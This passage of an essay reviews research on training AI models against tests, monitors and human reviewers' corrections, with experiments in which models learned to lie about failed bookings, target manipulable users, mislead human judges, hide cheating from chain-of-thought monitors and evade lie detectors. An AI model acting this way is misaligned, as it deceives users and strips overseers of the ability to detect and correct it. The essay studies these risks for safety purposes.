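The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. Since a small change is enough to pass the test, training will probably turn the 810 misaligned models that would have failed into misaligned models that pass. Nearly all the models then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. MacDermott calls the 10% figure probable because it depends on the path that training takes, whereas the 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule.

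He illustrates the difference with Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT. Both use the same test, but Bob has given people a reason to prepare for it.

### What the 50% depends on

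MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass a test as misaligned ones, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 2%. More tests help if they make different mistakes. The table extends his main example to two tests of equal quality. "Independent" means that one test's result doesn't help predict the other's, either among aligned models alone or among misaligned models alone.

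| How the developer uses the tests | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards failures on one test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Discards failures on two independent tests | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Discards failures on two tests with identical errors | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Trains on one test, discards failures on an independent one | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Trains on one test, discards failures on one with identical errors | 100 | 900 | 10% |

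Real tests fall somewhere in between. If half of the misaligned models that pass one test also pass the other, instead of a tenth, discarding failures on both gives 64%. Weak tests can also add up. Seven independent tests that each double the odds would raise a 1% chance to 56%.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. The forum post *When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?* (dil-leik-og, 2025) calls this very unrealistic, since the same community thinks up all the ideas. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. On average 10% still work, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying until a model passes gets an aligned one only 35% of the time, because a model eventually passes even when none of the ideas work. If ten models fail before one passes, the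 chance that the passing model is aligned is 19%.

Restarting also takes many complete training runs, on average 5.6 to get a pass with one test and about 11 with two independent tests. In practice, developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, which brings back some pressure to circumvent the test. MacDermott accepts this but argues that overfitting to a validation test is a much smaller problem than overfitting to a training objective.

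### The case for training on the check

MacDermott's example holds the share of aligned models at 10% whatever the developer does. dil-leik-og argues that training on a test can raise that share, and that the gain can outweigh the damage to the test. Let *A* mean that a model is aligned and *T* that it passes. Then

odds(*A* | *T*) = [*P*(*T* | *A*) / *P*(*T* | not *A*)] × odds(*A*),

where every term depends on how the developer trained the model. Training on the test usually shrinks the ratio in brackets, which measures how well the test tells the two kinds of model apart. But it may increase odds(*A*), the odds before testing.

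If training on the test made it worthless but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developer's first model would be more likely to be aligned than one that had passed the untouched test after several restarts. If the share rose only to 40%, restarting would be better for a developer who could afford it. A developer who could afford only one run and had to use the result would still prefer a 40% chance of an aligned model to a 10% chance.

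The earlier example of 1,000 code changes fits this pattern. When training repaired the visible faults, approval lost most of its value as a test. But approved code was slightly better than before, because more of the agent's changes were already good when they reached review.

Whether training on a test raises the aligned share may depend on when it happens. dil-leik-og suggests that a model too weak to fake a test might gain better values from training on it, and that those values might then persist. A more capable model whose values had already settled might only learn to fake. The effect also depends on what the rest of training rewards. If the main objective already gives models that fail the test ten more units of reward than models that pass, one unit for passing may change little, however close the passing models are in weight space. In a comment on MacDermott's post, dil-leik-og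 adds that ordinary training was never neutral, because its objective may already be correlated with the test.

Sometimes a developer can guarantee the property that a test measures. If the company's database library refused any query without a permission check, a test for missing checks would become useless for comparing versions of the agent, but the company would gladly accept that in exchange for the guarantee.

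In *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Rohan Subramani (2026) makes a broader case for training on such signals. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a monitor is a program that looks for misbehavior. Companies already train their models on the ratings of human or AI judges, which are proxies for good behavior. Subramani thinks the resulting models are helpful and honest in most contexts, despite systematic faults such as overselling incomplete work. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) similarly warns against "an isolated demand for rigor", since all training optimizes some proxy.

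Holding signals back also has a drawback. Subramani argues that it may be hard to get good behavior in high-stakes situations without ever training on similar ones, and observes that parents rarely leave a child's behavior uncorrected just to see whether the rest of the upbringing worked. If the company never trains its coding agent on the security engineer's verdicts, the agent will keep omitting permission checks, and the engineer will have to catch every omission.

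Subramani mainly hopes to train on several strong signals that fail in different ways. A model might find a way around any one of them, but if the others catch the easiest evasions, behaving well may be the easiest thing left to learn. Nanda makes the related point that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, generally favors whatever is easiest to learn. A check must be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on the task, but if the model can also do well by behaving properly, defeating the check only has to be harder to learn than good behavior. For example, writing a permission check takes a line or two of code, so an agent corrected for leaving it out has little to gain from hiding the omission. Subramani also cites experiments in which strong or combined monitors led to honest behavior instead of evasion.

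As an alternative to penalising a fault, Subramani suggests describing it in general terms, deriving a principle from it and training the model to apply that principle. A single complaint about the orders function could then become a rule for every query that touches customer data, and training on that rule could correct omissions that no reviewer had noticed. Training the model to copy the developer's edit seems less likely to do this.

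### The case for always keeping one check back

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers may train on a model's final output but never on its reasoning, or on any technique they use to analyse that reasoning, because they need the technique to discover misbehavior. John Wentworth, whom Subramani discusses as an opponent, objects even to training on judgements of outputs. He argues that such training solves some problems but also rewards bad behavior that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to find. His objection applies directly to training on corrections.

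Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, calls a held-out detector the "core load bearing idea". Developers who train on a model's outputs can still examine its chain of thought, and if they train on that, they can still examine its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity too and see nothing wrong, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to represent the misbehavior in a way the detector misses. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehavior, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

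Nanda answers that "held out detector" covers many tools, and that training against one may leave the others working. That may well be true, but a developer can only find out with a tool it didn't train on. A reader of Subramani's post similarly objects to training on every signal at once, because only a held-out check could show that good behavior is the more likely result. Subramani replies that developers can also reason about what a training method is likely to teach, but agrees that held-out signals are valuable, and would accept ones that resemble the training signals if that allowed much more training.

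The objection seems right to me as far as it goes. In dil-leik-og's formula, training on many signals may raise the odds before testing, but the company can't tell from the scores on those signals whether it did, just as it couldn't tell from the approval rate in the code-change example. This is a reason to keep at least one good check out of training, though the company can still train on the rest.

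Keeping a check out of the reward does not guarantee that it stays independent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training on outputs alone can also teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks safe. A check can also enter training by accident, as when OpenAI mistakenly graded some chains of thought. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research describes how such a mistake could go unnoticed. If the reasoning revealed a misaligned goal in about 15 of every 100,000 attempts, and a grader lowered the reward each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall score for monitorable reasoning stayed the same. Redwood acknowledges that OpenAI may already know this didn't happen.

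### Ranking checks by how much pressure they can bear

A middle position is to use different checks for different purposes. The company would train on signals that are plentiful and easy to get, use others only to compare training methods or versions, and reserve its best checks for deciding whether to stop a release. dil-leik-og also thinks some proxies should be used in training and others held back, and recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to drop. Beren Millidge, whom Subramani quotes, suggests keeping a set of tools that developers never train against and aborting the whole process if any of them raises an alarm.

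Every use of a check puts some pressure on the model to pass it, but the amount varies greatly. A penalty in the reward applies pressure at every training step. Choosing between finished versions applies less, as does investigating a failure and fixing its cause. One way to compare these uses is to count the bits of information the check provides. A pass or fail on a finished version provides at most one bit, while 1,000 accept or reject decisions can provide up to 1,000. A reserved check can therefore stay useful for a long time if the company consults it rarely, reveals only the overall verdict and doesn't train on individual failures.

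The scheme's value depends on how much the checks differ. If the company trained on half of the security engineer's verdicts and reserved the other half, it could use the reserved verdicts to test whether the agent had learned to satisfy the engineer on new code, but not to find the faults the engineer misses, because the same person would be judging both halves. To find those faults, the company would need a check that fails in different ways.

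### When the check is a person

Mowshowitz's rule allows training on outputs because developers can look for misbehavior elsewhere. In code review, the developer's judgement of the output is often the only check, so following the rule doesn't protect that check.

Gradient descent can't work backwards through a person's judgement to find its weak points, as it can with some automated detectors, so the agent has to find them by trial and error. Nanda finds training less worrying when no gradients pass through the detector. A commenter on Nanda's post suspects the opposite, because a trick learned by trial and error may also work on other detectors, while one found through gradients may work only on the detector used in training. Nanda replies that researchers should test this. If the commenter is right, code that gets past one developer will tend to get past a colleague too.

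A product with many users also collects judgements from people who notice different things. If one developer in five looks for permission checks, developers will penalise a missing check about a fifth of the time. Training on their pooled judgements can remove a fault that would have survived with a single reviewer. But the faults that remain will be those that almost no user notices, so one more ordinary user will add little as an independent check.

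Training on corrections is easier to defend when the faults are mundane. Subramani is keener on training away sloppy work and reward hacking than on training away scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. Subramani thinks developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming. Nanda sees little danger in using a model's internals to train it to write code with fewer unnecessary error handlers. A reader of Subramani's post objects that product teams who train on the chain of thought for mundane reasons could destroy the evidence needed to catch a scheming model later.

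In code review, whether a fault would be noticed some other way matters more than whether it is mundane. If the agent sorts a customer's orders the wrong way, anyone who opens the page can see it, so the company risks little by training on every such correction. A missing permission check can be just as innocent a mistake, but nobody may notice it until someone reads another customer's orders. Faults like that are where the company most needs a check that it keeps out of training.

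### When the company retrains every day

MacDermott's procedure starts over after each failure. A company that retrains its agent daily usually starts from the previous version, so each new version inherits faults that nobody has noticed. If Tuesday's version fails a held-out test, the company can go back to Monday's, but that version may have the same problem.

Frequent testing also gives a bad agent more chances to pass. Suppose a company tests 30 variants of one faulty agent, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 96%. Millidge compares this to multiple comparisons in statistics and proposes closer scrutiny for models tuned over more rounds. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. For the company to keep its overall chance of passing a faulty variant at or below 10%,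 each of the 30 tests could pass one at most 0.33% of the time.

Reviewers also change over those rounds. Nanda contrasts two ways of training against a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards that still works. If they keep retraining the probe along with the model, the model may become hard for any probe to read, though this would probably also change its behavior more effectively. A developer whose corrections feed into daily training resembles the retrained probe. As the developer learns to spot new kinds of fault, training removes those too, which improves the agent but leaves faults that are increasingly hard for the developer to learn to spot.

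In an exchange with Subramani about models that never stop learning, Steven Byrnes doubts that a fixed judge would solve the problem. He argues that the model would learn to fool the judge if optimisation were strong, and would gradually drift until small corrections could no longer bring it back if optimisation were weak. Subramani thinks that drift and correction could settle into a stable cycle if the signals were strong and varied enough. Users' daily accept and reject decisions could supply those corrections, but only for faults they notice.

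## Experiments: models trained on a signal they can influence

Whether users' corrections keep a model honest depends on what the model learns when its judges can be misled. Two studies in 2024 tested this with language models, one with simulated users and the other with real people as judges.

### Simulated users who could be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model to earn good ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, they rated its replies, and training made the well-rated replies more likely. The model had already been through safety training and at the start behaved well almost everywhere.

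In each of the four settings, a bad reply could get a good rating. In one, the model booked travel for users who could not see whether the booking tool had worked. In another, it talked with people about habits such as drug use, and they rated it higher when it encouraged them. After a few rounds of training, the model told users that failed bookings had gone through, and it encouraged the harmful habits. The booking result matches the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which a model can get a higher rating by hiding a failure than by reporting it.

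Few real users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second setting with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users could be swayed, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged harmful habits only with them, while giving the other 98% sound advice. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

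This weakens the argument for pooling many reviewers' judgements, which depends on the agent treating all developers alike. An agent that can see a developer's files and past requests might learn to write permission checks only for developers who look for them. The pressure to do so would be weaker than in the experiment, though, because the simulated users rewarded the bad reply, while a developer who overlooks a missing check is indifferent to it.

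Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The model still encouraged harmful habits but scored better on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to recognise as a fault. Because the filter determined which conversations the model trained on, the faults that remained were the ones it missed.

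The same problems appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, for reasons of cost and ethics. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones for these problems to arise. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. However, a coding agent often has information about whose project it is working on.

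### People judging answers from before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could count how often people approved wrong work.

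| Task and training signal | Change in approval rate | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both catch rates are for the same questions. The programmers caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards. The catch rate also fell in the earlier example of 1,000 changes, but there the agent may have improved.

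Inattention does not explain the result, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Training had changed the kind of mistake the model made, so the errors were no longer independent of the people checking them.

Training never used these people's verdicts, so in that sense they were a held-out check. But they became much less effective because the training signal had the same weaknesses as they did. Wen and colleagues noticed in a pilot study that people usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. In the main study, the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Models trained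 on the true answers misled people far less often.

### A flaw in the training set-up

Later work has cast doubt on how far the reading results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) re-examines the code. It is by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who also co-led the study with simulated users. They found that the training software had cut each passage to 482 tokens (short pieces of text), when the average passage has about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to be right, and the reward could only reflect how convincing its argument sounded.

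They then retrained with the full passages, the general reward model, and a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

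According to the ICLR Blogposts piece, the original study's first author said that the reward model's limited view followed an earlier experiment, in which human judges had not seen the whole story either. The piece replies that those judges had other help. It covers only one of the three settings, and nobody judged the repaired model's answers by hand. In the programming task, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, a milder fault, and the re-examination did not repeat that training.

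People in the study approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The re-examination leaves that count unchanged but changes the likely reason for it, at least in the reading task, where convincing arguments helped the model because it could rarely find the correct answer. This fits Nanda's view that a check needs to be very robust only if a model cannot do well without defeating it. For a coding agent, the danger is greatest with faults that the agent cannot fix and the developer can barely detect, such as a rare crash that neither can reproduce.

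### Training on real people's reactions

Companies can also run such experiments on their own users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users mark about one reply in a thousand with a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They tested three versions of the chat model with real users, each on at least a million prompts.

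| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. With the highest weight on hearts, there were about 28 more hearts and 2,100 more goodbyes per 100,000 replies. This fault is much milder than those in the simulations, but it came from training on feedback from real users.

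Han and colleagues also suggest using the heart predictor to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave, but none of those models had trained directly on hearts. In the later test, the predictor correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but a separate helpfulness score and researchers' reading of the replies showed that more hearts no longer meant a more helpful model. Han and colleagues therefore advise against using the predictor alone.

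Part of the problem may lie in the reward model rather than the users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live test of a video recommender in which training directly on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a learned reward model. The paper argues that direct feedback leaves less room for reward hacking. However, the test measured only watch time, so it can't show whether users were better served.

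Written complaints carry more information than a heart or a click. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of messages, users asked for another attempt and gave some indication of what was wrong. A language model rewrote the answer to address the complaint and was then trained to prefer the rewrite. Ten people each compared 50 pairs of replies from the original and trained models, and preferred the trained model's reply in 73% of cases. Feedback from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten, which is a reason to collect corrections from many reviewers.

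The gains depended heavily on filtering. In a test where an AI judge stood in for the user, unfiltered rewrites raised the score by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 for rewrites filtered by reward models. The conversations were a fixed set, so the model could not influence later feedback. ChatGPT's replies had been replaced with another model's, so users' complaints were about different replies from the ones used in training. Jin and colleagues expect continual training on live conversations to bring larger gains, but they did not test this.

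One reason to filter user feedback is that users sometimes praise a model for going along with improper requests. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that, partly for this reason, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Training on the content of complaints improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

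### Faults that the judge misses too

These mixed results may partly reflect how researchers measure improvement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is more useful than it looks because AI judges often miss the faults it fixes. They introduced small faults into 2,000 good answers, such as changing a database command to delete all users instead of only inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with or without a comment on the fault. A further 1,000 cases used real complaints.

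| Model and source of feedback | Fault fixed without feedback | Fault fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, damaged answers | 86% | 96% |
| Smaller model, damaged answers | 43% | 78% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge then compared the two versions in cases where only the one with feedback had fixed the fault. With real complaints, it preferred the fixed version in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when their reward model compared answers rewritten to address a complaint with fresh answers from the same model. It preferred the rewritten answer 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 19% when it could not.

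A model is also worse at judging faults that it cannot fix alone. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the larger model as the judge in a separate comparison, it chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the fault unaided, and in 72% of those where it had needed feedback. The results for real complaints are less certain, because a language model decided whether each fault was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's.

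This is a strong argument for training on corrections, since developers can tell an agent about faults it would not find alone. It also limits how useful AI judges are as a held-out check. A judge that resembles the agent will tend to overlook the same faults, even if the agent is never trained on the judge's verdicts.

### Automated monitors in the reward

An automated monitor is easier to study than a reviewer because researchers can keep it fixed, measure how much misbehavior it catches, and then add it to the reward. OpenAI published such an experiment in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized coding agents when a monitor found signs of cheating in their chain of thought. The agents became more capable with a little of this training, and cheated no more than agents trained without the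 monitor. After too much of it, they still cheated at a significant rate, but their reasoning no longer revealed it.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI studied what determines whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. Their models answered questions about information they had been given, such as a finance chief's question about whether anything had gone wrong recently. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted that information. A detector examined the model's internal activity for signs of lying, and simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector had flagged it. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

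If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie chosen at random earns on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*,

which is less than the truth earns whenever *t* is above one third. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, a random lie would have earned 0.29. A model trained against that detector nevertheless lied in 93% of its answers, because its lies were mostly of the kind that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers.

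Those figures come from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to each question and learns from their scores. Models trained this way became mostly deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers written in advance, the rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model that tries out its own answers can discover which lies succeed, and training on a fixed set of answers gives it much less opportunity to do so. By this reasoning, a company takes less risk by training once on a stored set of corrections than by letting its agent practise against a model of its reviewers.

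A penalty for departing from the original, honest model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed lying towards zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. But such a penalty may not always make a model more open. In a preliminary comparison of two training runs, too few to settle the matter, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute found that both models learned to exploit flaws in their coding tasks, but only the model trained without the penalty produced reasoning that matched its actions.

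Cundy and Gleave recommend that anyone training with a lie detector use one that catches more than 90% of lies, choose training methods with little exploration, penalize drift strongly, and keep another monitor out of training. They tested only one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they expect the exact thresholds to differ in other settings.

### An accident at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of chains of thought. During part of the training of some recent models, the language models that graded their work could also read their reasoning. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed the investigation, this affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though it is unclear whether the figure covers all of the training or only part of it. Redwood adds that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of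 its models.

To check for damage, OpenAI compared the grades given with and without access to the reasoning and found no measurable difference. It also scored how well a monitor could detect misbehavior from the reasoning, and the score stayed roughly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning, usually on more samples than the accident had affected, and this did not substantially change the properties it examined.

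Redwood Research mostly agrees that serious harm is unlikely. The evidence rules out a large effect on the grades but not a small one. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so a 1% shift caused by the reasoning could go unnoticed. Such models are also trained so extensively that even weak pressure might add up, and OpenAI does not publish the scale of the training. The further experiments did not test Redwood's main worry, that a model might stop making rare remarks about misaligned goals. Redwood says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused, and puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such remarks at perhaps 3%.

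OpenAI found the mistake by building a system to search its training runs, not by noticing a change in a model's behavior. Outsiders had no sign of it either. After Anthropic's mistake became known, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same problem. A software company could make the equivalent mistake by storing the security engineer's reserved verdicts in the log it uses for training, and might never notice it from the engineer's approval rate.

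### From monitors to expert reviewers

Unlike these monitors and simulated users, an expert developer reviewing an agent's work can run the program, ask the agent to explain itself, and remember what broke last month. A developer also judges far fewer outputs than a monitor, which can score every attempt an agent makes in training, so the agent has fewer chances to find weaknesses in the developer's judgment. This protection weakens if the company trains a reward model to imitate its developers, because the agent can then train against that model as often as the company likes.

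On the other hand, people may catch too few errors even before any training. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues caught about 70% of wrong programs at that stage, well short of the 90% that Cundy and Gleave recommend for a lie detector. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the programmers were students with ten minutes for each unfamiliar problem. A developer who knows the project may catch more, though fatigue at the end of a long day may lower the rate.

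Fixed monitors also can't show what happens to independent judgement, because they do not get tired or come to trust an agent that has done well for weeks. The simulated reviewers in the lunar lander experiments and the simulated users did not model fatigue or growing trust either.

None of these studies trained an agent on experts' corrections of its own work and then measured how many of its remaining faults those experts caught. Wen and colleagues came closest, but they trained on stand-ins for human judgement, not on their evaluators' verdicts. A direct test would need versions of an agent from before and after such training, reviewers who do not know which version wrote each change, and a reliable record of every change's faults from a source other than those reviewers. If the reviewers worked just as carefully on both versions but caught a smaller share of the trained agent's faults,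 the training would have made the agent's errors less independent of the reviewers.

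## Studies of reviewers: what an approval measures

A company that trains AI agents on its reviewers' decisions relies on the reviewers to approve good work and reject bad work. Researchers have studied how well people do this by giving them work with known faults and by reading what reviewers wrote when they accepted or rejected real changes.

### Checks that miss the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted AI output without checking it carefully. Some had decided not to check because the task mattered little or they were in a hurry. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist. One had checked the AI's work closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

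The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made an automatic check fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the check did not detect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants readily recognised the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

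Few of these participants had relied on the automatic check alone. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the fault. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

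| Furthest point reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

A log of these sessions would record the 43 unresolved defects as accepted work. Confidence ratings would not help much to identify them, since participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of that difference must be time spent on the repair.

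Approvals were also more reliable when they came from more skilled programmers. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The rate varied even more by defect, and participants resolved the one in the billing task 75% of the time but the one in another task only 8% of the time. A company that trained on these corrections would have about nine times as many examples of the first defect as of the second, assuming the agent made both equally often.

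After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed and learned what they had missed. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They chose better tests and read the results more accurately, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. Developers seldom learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

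A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is tentative because the second group had only six people. If it holds up, training that removes an agent's visible failures also removes the events that prompt reviewers to look harder, so it affects their judgement as well as the agent's errors.

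The tasks were short, the code was unfamiliar, and nothing depended on the outcome. One participant mentioned putting in less effort for that reason. A developer who has to maintain the code might check it more carefully, but would also have more code to check.

### When the process looks reasonable

Reviewers often judge an agent's work partly by its account of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this with a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

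In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants could read the full record of the agent's steps, but they found it long and repetitive.

The second study compared ways of summarising that record. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two formats, so the comparison is rough. People who approved a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

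Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list and compared it with the original display. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. With the new interface, they identified wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they approved a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The interface put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise.

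An approval given on this basis partly measures how well the agent explains itself. Training on such approvals will reward better explanations as well as better work, as Lang and colleagues' theory predicts for reviewers who see only a log.

### What a rejection measures

In open-source software, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can merge or close. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 9,799 pull requests that showed signs of human review, submitted by five coding agents. They read 353 of the rejected requests and 364 of the merged ones, including the comments, test results and later edits.

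Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% had workflow reasons, such as a duplicate change or inactivity. In the remaining 33.1%, the maintainers left no visible reason. Agent failures therefore account for between 36% and 69% of rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were the agent's fault.

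This uncertainty is large enough to change which agent looks better. Maintainers rejected 46% of the pull requests from an agent called Devin and 29% of those from OpenAI's Codex. But Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure in only 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's. Multiplying the two rates gives clear failures in about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's, which reverses the order. If every unexplained rejection were also a failure, the figures would be about 25% and 24%. A company that trained on raw rejections would penalise its agent for the habits of the projects where people use it.

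Recording a pull request as accepted also leaves out information. In 7.7% of the merged pull requests, a reviewer added their own commits before merging, often to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions. In another 7.7%, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback. If a log kept only the final outcome, the agent's first version would count as a success in both cases, and the correction, which is the most useful part for training, would be lost. Most merges (79.1%) showed neither feedback nor a reviewer's commit. Some of those reviewers will have read the code and found nothing wrong, and others may hardly have looked, but both are recorded the same way.

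### Approval by habit

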